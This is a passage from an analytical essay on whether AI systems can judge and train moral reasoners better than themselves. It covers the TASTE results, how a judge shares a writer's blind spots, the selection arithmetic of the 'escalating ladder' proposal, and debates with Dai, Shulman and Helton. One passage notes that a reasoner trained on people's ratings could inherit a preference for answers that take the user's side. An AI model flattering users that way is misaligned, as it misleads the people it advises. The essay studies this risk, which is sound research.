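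Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on *TASTE*, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. A commenter on the LessWrong post about the test objected that neither people nor models had a proper chance to think, since people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models wrote little and couldn't search the web. That's a reasonable complaint about what the test measures, but people still reached 77% under those conditions.

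Models might be better or worse at judging moral answers than research proposals. They have read a great deal about right and wrong, as Millidge points out in his argument for optimism, and probably very little about how experienced researchers rank one another's proposals. But researchers can learn from how earlier projects turned out, and nobody gets that kind of feedback on how much a promise to the dead should count. In both fields, a model that disagrees with the experts may be right.

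The 92 pairs are also the clear ones. A moral equivalent would be a good answer to Daniel paired with one that leaves out the son. Hard moral cases are more like the pairs that Baig and colleagues excluded, on which the researchers agreed only about half the time.

### When the judge makes the writer's mistakes

A model that judges its own answers has the same blind spots when judging as when answering. Suppose it answers 100 moral questions and gets 60 right, by whatever standard we choose. When it judges other people's answers, it accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, it would accept 54 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so 87% of the accepted answers would be right.

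But suppose 30 of the model's 40 mistakes come from overlooking people whom nobody mentions, like Ruth's son. It overlooks them again when it judges, so it accepts 27 of these 30 answers, the same rate as for right answers. It accepts only two of its other ten mistakes. In total, it accepts 54 right answers and 29 wrong ones, so only 65% of the answers it accepts are right. If all 40 mistakes came from overlooking such people, it would accept 36 of them, and the share would be 60%, the same as before judging.

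The rate at which a judge accepts wrong answers therefore depends on who wrote them. GPT 5.4 accepted only 12% of the incorrect basketball scores, but the researchers had made those up. If the model has partly learned a wrong score, it may well both give that score and accept it. If it accepted 60% of its own wrong scores, only 57% of the scores it accepted would be right, instead of 87%.

Writing more answers doesn't help much if they all leave out the same person. A different model might help, as long as it makes different mistakes. Davidson and colleagues compared GPT 5.4 with Gemini 3 Flash on stock-market prices. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their mistakes coincided more than twice as often as chance would predict. One model could still correct some of the other's mistakes. If each were wrong 5% of the time and their mistakes coincided at twice the chance rate, the second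 model would be wrong in only 10% of the cases that the first got wrong.

Models may share more of their mistakes in ethics. In Soffer's study, three models agreed with one another on medical dilemmas far more often than physicians did. Kasat and colleagues found that the 13 models, whatever their size or design, mostly argued from general principles, whereas most adults appeal to law and social order. A second model with the same habits could easily approve of an answer because it sounds principled. Researchers can find shared mistakes about stock prices by looking up the price, but they have no similar record to check if two models both give the promise to Ruth too much weight.

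### A comparison researchers could make now

None of the studies described here tests the same model on both writing and judging moral answers by a single standard. The philosophers' checklists would make this possible. A model could answer each dilemma ten times and then pick its best answer without seeing the checklist. Researchers could then score all ten answers against the checklist to see whether the model's picks score higher than its average answer.

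Suppose the average answer scores 50, the model's picks average 53, and the best answers to each dilemma average 60. The model's judgment gains three of the ten points a perfect judge would gain. The researchers would also have to test picking the longest answer each time, because long answers tend to score well on checklists. If those answers also averaged 53, the model might only be preferring longer answers.

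A different model could then pick from the first model's answers. If its picks scored 57, the first model must have missed good points in its own answers that another model could detect. If its picks also scored 53, both models might miss the same good points, or the remaining differences might be hard for any judge to detect without the checklist. Asking philosophers to pick from the same answers, also without the checklist, could help show which explanation is right.

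## Could judges train moral reasoners better than themselves?

If someone can recognise better moral answers than she could write, an AI system trained on her scores might learn to write better answers than hers. It might then be good enough to score the next system. Similarly, a violin teacher can produce pupils who outplay her, even though she has to judge their playing by ear. Scoring moral answers is mostly like teaching the violin, and less like coaching runners, where the coach can use a stopwatch to see which training makes athletes faster than she ever was.

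### The escalating ladder

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), proposes repeating this step many times to build AI systems that do moral philosophy better than people, a plan he calls an escalating ladder. Philosophers design tests for AI systems and grade the answers, and developers modify the systems to do better. If philosophers can recognise work above their own level, this should produce systems somewhat more competent than most philosophers. Each generation of systems then grades the next.

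The graders are supposed to reward competence rather than agreement. A philosopher who thinks Daniel should keep Ruth's secret would give full marks to a skilful case for telling her daughters.

Bentham's Bulldog doesn't claim that the ladder is sure to work. He puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, by this or any other method. The ladder itself depends on three claims:

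1. People can recognise good philosophy better than they can write it.
2. The same is true of every later judge.
3. More competent reasoning leads towards the truth or, if there are no moral truths, towards whatever moral progress is possible.

### Judging philosophy above your own level

Bentham's Bulldog supports the first claim with the example of Derek Parfit, whose work is indeed easier to admire than to equal. But readers know that Parfit is good partly because other philosophers have told them so. It is also much easier to see that he is better than a student than to tell which of two papers at his level is better. The ladder depends on the harder skill, because a system that already writes good philosophy learns only from scores that separate its better answers from its merely good ones. Ethics consultants who rated written advice were most accurate about the records that experts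 considered strong or poor.

A reader of Forethought, the newsletter that published the essay, asked why anyone should believe the first claim. The question is fair, because no experiment described so far has compared how well people write moral answers with how well the same people judge them.

On the second claim, Bentham's Bulldog argues that judging is easier than producing in other fields and seems to be in philosophy too, so it would be a bit surprising if this abruptly stopped being true at some level. But the advantage could fade gradually instead. And in some of those other fields, the advantage comes from a test that works at every level. A proof checker, for example, checks a schoolchild's proof in the same way as one that no mathematician could have found. But a philosopher who can't follow an argument may be unable to tell whether it is deep or confused.

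In a podcast interview for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse was sceptical that repeated self-evaluation by AIs would work as well as it needs to. He and Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, also discussed the danger that people will select against moral conclusions that seem weird to them and so lock in something mediocre. Grading for competence is meant to prevent this, but Adelstein allows graders to treat a sufficiently wrong conclusion as evidence of bad reasoning, as they would if an argument concluded that the Earth is flat. The rule is sensible for claims about the Earth's shape, but a grader in 1785 could have used it to fail Jeremy Bentham's defence of sex between men.

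### Equally good reasoning, opposite conclusions

Bentham's Bulldog himself worries about the third claim, because the ideal Kantian philosopher, who thinks we may not treat people in certain ways even to bring about better results, may be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian. Suppose the genetic test on Ruth's tissue is negative, and two AI advisers consider Daniel's promise. The Kantian adviser recommends silence, while the utilitarian one recommends telling because it predicts that the daughters and their brother will be happier if they know about one another. Both get the facts right, answer every objection and never contradict themselves.

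If the graders reward only competence, both advisers get full marks, and nothing in training pushes either towards the other. Each would become more skilful at defending the theory it started with. The philosophers' checklists for moral dilemmas gave nearly equal scores to strong answers with opposite conclusions. That is good in a fair test, but a model can't learn from those scores which conclusion to reach.

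Bentham's Bulldog has two replies. The first is that anyone competent enough in biology can see that the theory of evolution is true, so presumably a reasoner competent enough in philosophy could see that certain moral theories are true. The second is that people already know things that consistency can't establish. For example, we know that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago, complete with fossils and false memories, even though someone could believe it did without contradiction. Whatever gives us this knowledge might give AIs moral knowledge too.

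The second reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks philosophy is only about consistency. It helps less with Daniel's question, because the Kantian and the utilitarian both know that the universe is old, and whatever ability they used to learn this hasn't settled their disagreement about promises. The analogy with biology has a similar weakness, since biologists had fossils, and later genes, to compare their theories with.

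If moral truth depends on what people would value after reflection, the ladder's task is easier. Bentham's Bulldog points out that an AI could check what people would care about under given conditions. If there are no moral truths of any kind, the ladder can still remove factual mistakes and contradictions.

### How much a weak judge can add

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question, a judge scores them and we keep the one with the highest score. We can work out how good that answer will be if quality and scores both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages, and let *r* be the correlation between them. Then

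quality = *r* × score + error,

where the error is unrelated to the score and averages zero. The highest of 16 scores is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The answer we keep is therefore better than the model's average answer by about 1.77*r* standard deviations.

With a perfect judge (*r* = 1), the gain is the full 1.77, and an answer that far above average is better than about 96% of the model's answers. The gain falls to 0.88 with *r* = 0.5 and to 0.35 with *r* = 0.2. An answer 0.35 above average is better than about 64% of the answers. With *r* = 0 there is no gain, and with a negative *r* the selected answers are worse than average.

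These numbers are encouraging for the ladder in one way, because a judge who is only slightly better than chance could, in principle, teach a model a great deal. A judge with *r* = 0.2 picks the better of two random answers only 56% of the time. But suppose developers could train the model until its average answer was as good as the ones this judge selects, and then repeat the process. If nothing else changed, ten rounds would raise the average answer by 3.5 standard deviations, making it better than 99.9% of the original ones.

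Writing more answers is a poor substitute for a better judge. The highest of 1,000 scores is about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so with *r* = 0.2 the gain rises only to 0.65. With *r* = 0.4, the gain is 0.71 from just 16 answers.

However, *r* depends on the answers as well as the judge. If the judge's errors are as large as the typical differences in quality between the first model's answers, *r* is about 0.71, and the first round gains 1.25 standard deviations. If a later model's answers differ only a fifth as much and the judge's errors stay the same size, *r* falls to about 0.2. The gain is then 0.35 of a much smaller standard deviation, or 0.07 of the original one. Unless the judges improve along with the writers, each round gains less than the one before.

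Nobody knows *r* for the hardest part of a moral answer, because nobody has an independent measure of quality to compare the scores with. The *TASTE* experiment tested how well models choose between research proposals, using experienced researchers' preferences as the standard. Most models were close to chance, which would mean an *r* near zero.

### What the next judge inherits

The ten-round calculation assumed that every judge is as good as the first. If each new judge learns by copying the last one's scores, it will probably be worse. Suppose the philosophers start with *r* = 0.5, each new judge's scores correlate at 0.9 with the previous judge's, and the new errors are random. Then *r* shrinks by a tenth with every copy, to 0.30 after five copies and 0.17 after ten. By the tenth copy, the gain per round has fallen from 0.88 to 0.31.

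Perfect copying could also be a problem, because the new judge would inherit every mistake. Suppose a promise to a dying person deserves a weight of 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, but philosophers think it deserves 50 and score answers lower the further they are from 50. The first model's answers give the promise a weight of about 70. Among these answers, those with lower weights get higher scores and are also better, so training improves the model.

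The model stops improving once its answers are centred on 50. An answer with a weight of 45 and one with a weight of 55 then get the same score, although the first is better, so *r* has fallen to zero. If a different model started at 40, training would make it worse by moving it up to 50. A new judge that has inherited the philosophers' opinion will also score answers at 50 highest, and so will its successors. Meanwhile the answers may become clearer, more thorough and harder to argue with, so that people trust them more.

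Grading for competence wouldn't stop a moral reasoner from inheriting its judges' error if the philosophers judging it regard any weight far from 50 as a sign of poor judgment. The reasoner could also inherit a preference for answers that take the user's side, which people showed when they rated advice about their own quarrels.

A judge is more useful if it makes different mistakes from the last one, because errors in different directions partly cancel out over many rounds. The ladder needs judges that become better at judging, but it directly rewards better writing, and judging and writing don't always improve together. Razin and colleagues trained a model to judge routes almost perfectly, but it still couldn't produce one. In Davidson and colleagues' experiments with invented facts, more training mostly closed the gap between judging and answering, because the models' answers caught up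 with their judgments. Something similar could happen on the ladder, with each round reducing the advantage of judging over writing that the next round depends on.

### What makes philosophy good?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has argued for years that people don't understand philosophy well enough to automate it safely. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he wants our understanding of what we are doing when we do philosophy to be at least as good as our understanding of mathematics or science. Without that understanding, we can't say what a judge of philosophy should reward. In the discussion of another post, *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Dai says it would let an AI distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones.

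A proof can end a debate in mathematics, but in philosophy, Dai points out, people can keep adding arguments, objections and replies, and perhaps no fixed number of rounds is enough to settle every question. He compares philosophy to a computer that is allowed to change its answer any number of times. The computer may eventually reach the right answer and stop changing it, but nobody watching can tell whether that has happened yet. Similarly, advice to Daniel might survive ninety-nine objections and fail on the hundredth.

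Dai also divides philosophical reasoning into three activities. Philosophers propose ideas and arguments, evaluate them, and change how they do both in response to what they have heard. The first and third are hard to train, because there are too few examples of people proposing new ideas, and nobody can observe how a philosopher's mind changes as she thinks. Developers could instead train a model only to evaluate arguments, then search for the ones it scores highest. Dai thinks there is some chance that this would work well, but sees no reason to be confident that leaving out the other two activities would avoid disaster.

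A philosopher may never have considered what a child given up for adoption might be owed. Once someone tells her about Ruth's son, she may look for people like him in every case she judges afterwards. A model trained on her earlier scores won't have made that change, which is why the third activity matters. The ladder is less rigid than a single fixed judge because it replaces the judge every round. But each new judge learns from its predecessor's scores, so it may not reach the conclusions the philosopher would have reached through her own thinking.

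In the same discussion with Dai, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested that a cooperative AI could help people work out what good philosophy is. Dai answered that this is a philosophical problem too, so if people built an AI without making much progress on it, the AI probably wouldn't help much. Shah saw no argument for that conclusion. He thought AI might even narrow the gap between technological and philosophical progress, because humans are only just capable of philosophy, which may leave more room to improve. He called his intuitions about this fragile and probably wrong.

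Dai's answer seems too strong, because people can be good at something without having a theory of it. Mathematicians produced excellent work for centuries before anyone had a formal account of proof. But mathematicians could check one another's proofs, and it is less clear how an AI would discover that its theory of good philosophy was wrong.

A more radical reply is that philosophy is a science like any other. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) attributes this view to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who holds that philosophy differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another, and that it advances through small contributions by thousands of researchers. If so, AIs that can do the other sciences should be able to do philosophy too, with many copies working on small problems at once. The post also quotes Dai, who finds it suspicious that the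 same AI methods should happen to work equally well for philosophy and the other sciences when people seem to make progress in them so differently. The post concludes that Dai is more likely to be right. One commenter adds that logic and probability theory give us imperfect formal accounts of mathematics and science, while philosophy has nothing remotely similar.

A commenter on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) suggests that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences, and Dai agrees that this could be true. The commenter also thinks people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they regularly check their reasoning against reality, and that they learn more by building institutions or technology and seeing what fails. Learning this way would help with the factual parts of moral advice, but not with judging how much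 a promise to the dead matters.

The most practical reply comes from another commenter in the discussion with Dai, who points out that answering moral questions well enough for a pretty good future may be much easier than answering them perfectly. Dai accepts that we might be lucky in this way but doesn't want to rely on it. Bentham's Bulldog likewise thinks that AIs will probably get closer to the right answers than humans do, even if they don't reach them. A system that always noticed Ruth's son and never contradicted itself would be a better adviser than most people, even if it weighed the promise no better than they do.

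### Learning to recognise a good cipher

Dai has also used cryptography to question whether judging is easier than producing. In an online discussion, someone had argued that it clearly is. They said that recognising a good cipher is easier than designing one, and that recognising an attack is easier than thinking of it. They said the same about good arguments that a formal definition of security leaves something out.

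Dai answered with the example of AES, a standard encryption method. Before anyone could judge whether such a cipher was good, cryptographers had to discover the kinds of attack it would face. One is differential cryptanalysis, which looks for patterns in how small changes to a message alter its encrypted form. Dai guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth as long as acquiring this knowledge. Nobody can yet prove that AES is secure. He suggested that if somebody worked out how to recognise a secure cipher for certain, finding one would be trivial compared with all the earlier work.

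Both sides can be right, because they count the work differently. Someone who already knows the attacks can judge a new cipher faster than she could design one. But judging took most of the effort if we include the decades people spent learning what to look for. The ladder starts with philosophers who may still be early in learning what to look for in moral answers. If so, they could judge every answer more easily than they could write it and still miss serious flaws that nobody has discovered yet.

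Cryptographers also have a way to learn that they were wrong. An attacker who reads a secret message without the key has shown that the cipher is weak, whatever its designers think of the attack. Moral philosophers have a similar test only for contradictions and factual mistakes.

### Choosing reasoners by their record elsewhere

If people can't check moral answers directly, perhaps they can check the reasoner. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that the most promising plan may be one from the researcher Carl Shulman, which works like this:

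1. Developers train many highly capable AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or general approaches to reasoning. One AI might trust intuitions about particular cases, while another prefers broad principles. They could also differ in how much they value simple theories over ones that fit the data closely.
2. They test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
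3. They put the moral questions to the AIs whose approaches did best.

The plan avoids the weakest point of the ladder because the first selection doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of moral arguments. It resembles the proposal to calibrate an instrument on part of its range and then use it on the rest. Approaches that make an AI overconfident or careless with evidence would probably lower its forecasting scores, and would also make its moral advice worse.

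Two AIs can do equally well on every checkable question and still disagree about ethics. Suppose one thinks the dead have interests and the other thinks they don't. Their disagreement doesn't affect how well they prove theorems or forecast elections, so the tests can't show which one to ask about Ruth's secret. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that reasoning alone may not lead to the right moral view without the right starting intuitions. The tests might even favor the wrong approach. An AI that learns to ignore its intuitions whenever it has data could forecast very well, but if it also ignored them in ethics, it might have no starting point for moral reasoning.

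The same selection arithmetic applies here. If success on checkable questions has a correlation of 0.2 with the quality of moral reasoning, the constitution that does best on those questions out of 16 would be about 0.35 standard deviations better than average at moral reasoning. That improvement would be worth having, but we can't measure the correlation without already knowing which moral reasoning is good.

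Bentham's Bulldog hopes that the same training would also improve the AIs' intuitions, because familiar biases distort many human intuitions. For example, people often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers. Training could plausibly correct errors that show up as inconsistencies, such as caring no more about 20,000 deaths than about 2,000 when nothing else differs. It is less clear how training would correct the feeling that a promise to a dying woman is especially serious, since people disagree about whether that feeling is a bias.

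One commenter on Forethought's newsletter suggested repairing the plan by thinking carefully about how ethics differs from checkable fields and adjusting for it, rather than simply extrapolating from those fields. Bentham's Bulldog replied that we could also test the AIs on philosophical questions where we are confident of the answer, which would rule out a reasoner that approved of setting fire to cats. The commenter thought this an improvement, but objected that it doesn't address how we decide which answers to label as right. We could also ask whether the AIs' basic rules of reasoning seem plausible. Both suggestions are sensible, but they bring back some of the moral and philosophical judgment that Shulman's plan was meant to avoid.

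### When separately trained judges agree

Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several AIs as judges and trusting them on the subjects where they agree, because they should converge if they are all finding the truth. He would also compare the ladder with other methods, including Shulman's, and count agreement between very different approaches as evidence.

Agreement is good evidence only if the AIs would probably have disagreed had they been wrong. Suppose ten AIs choose between silence and telling in Daniel's case, and each is right 70% of the time. If they make mistakes independently, all ten choose telling, and we began with no view either way, the odds that they are right are nearly 5,000 to 1.

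Now suppose there is a 20% chance that something in their shared training data has fixed all ten answers, and that such an answer is right only half the time. The chance that all ten agree on the right answer is then about 12.3%, made up of 10% from the shared influence and 2.3% from independent judgment. The chance that they all agree on the wrong answer is 10%, nearly all of it from the shared influence. A unanimous verdict is therefore right only about 55% of the time. That is worse than the 66% we could expect from one AI, because independent judges this unreliable would rarely all agree, so unanimity usually comes from the shared influence.

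In the same example, an eight-to-two split would be much better evidence, because it would rule out the shared influence and the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. Real influences seldom affect every AI or none, so one may affect eight and miss two. Still, anyone relying on agreement has to know how the AIs came to agree.

Developers could make the AIs more independent by using different training texts, different methods and graders from different philosophical traditions. This would help most with mistakes that come from one tradition or one set of graders. It would help less with mistakes that most of humanity has made, because nearly all the texts contain them.

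A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* proposes a looser test. Researchers would build better and better models of philosophical reasoning and check whether each model still judges the others' answers acceptable, even when it would have answered differently. They would also compare the models with groups of people who had time to think in a protected setting. Dai replies that this could work but seems much riskier than understanding philosophy first, because all the models might fail on a class of problems that nobody knew to test for.

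Too much agreement might even be a bad sign. In *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, Helton (2024) imagines two large communities of philosophers that last for centuries. In one, nearly everyone agrees on fundamental questions such as how we should live, and people argue only about the details. In the other, no consensus lasts. Helton finds it obvious that something is wrong with the first community, though not necessarily the agreement itself. For example, its members might agree because they are closed-minded. She argues that, for at least some philosophical questions, lasting and widespread agreement conflicts with what an ideal community would aim for.

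Her intuition is easier to share about free will than about slavery, where lasting agreement looks like success. But her suspicion applies quite well to the ladder, because if every generation of judges marks down answers that seem strange to it, the AIs will end up agreeing whether or not they have found the truth.

If careful AIs kept disagreeing, on the other hand, that wouldn't prove they were bad at philosophy. Helton cites an argument by Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath that neither reflective equilibrium nor reasoning by the rules of probability guarantees that philosophers will converge. Two AIs could start from different points, use either method flawlessly, and never agree about Daniel's promise.

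Researchers could test the ladder on moral questions that people have since become confident about. They could train several models only on texts written before 1785, run the ladder separately from each with graders who stick to the opinions of the time, and see whether the models come to reject slavery and the death penalty for sex between men. Later ideas would have to be kept out of the texts and the grading, and it is doubtful that enough writing survives to train a capable model. If the models converged on the opinions of 1785, their agreement would be evidence of a shared error. If they converged on today's views, the ladder would have corrected its first judges' errors at least once, by a standard that most people now accept.
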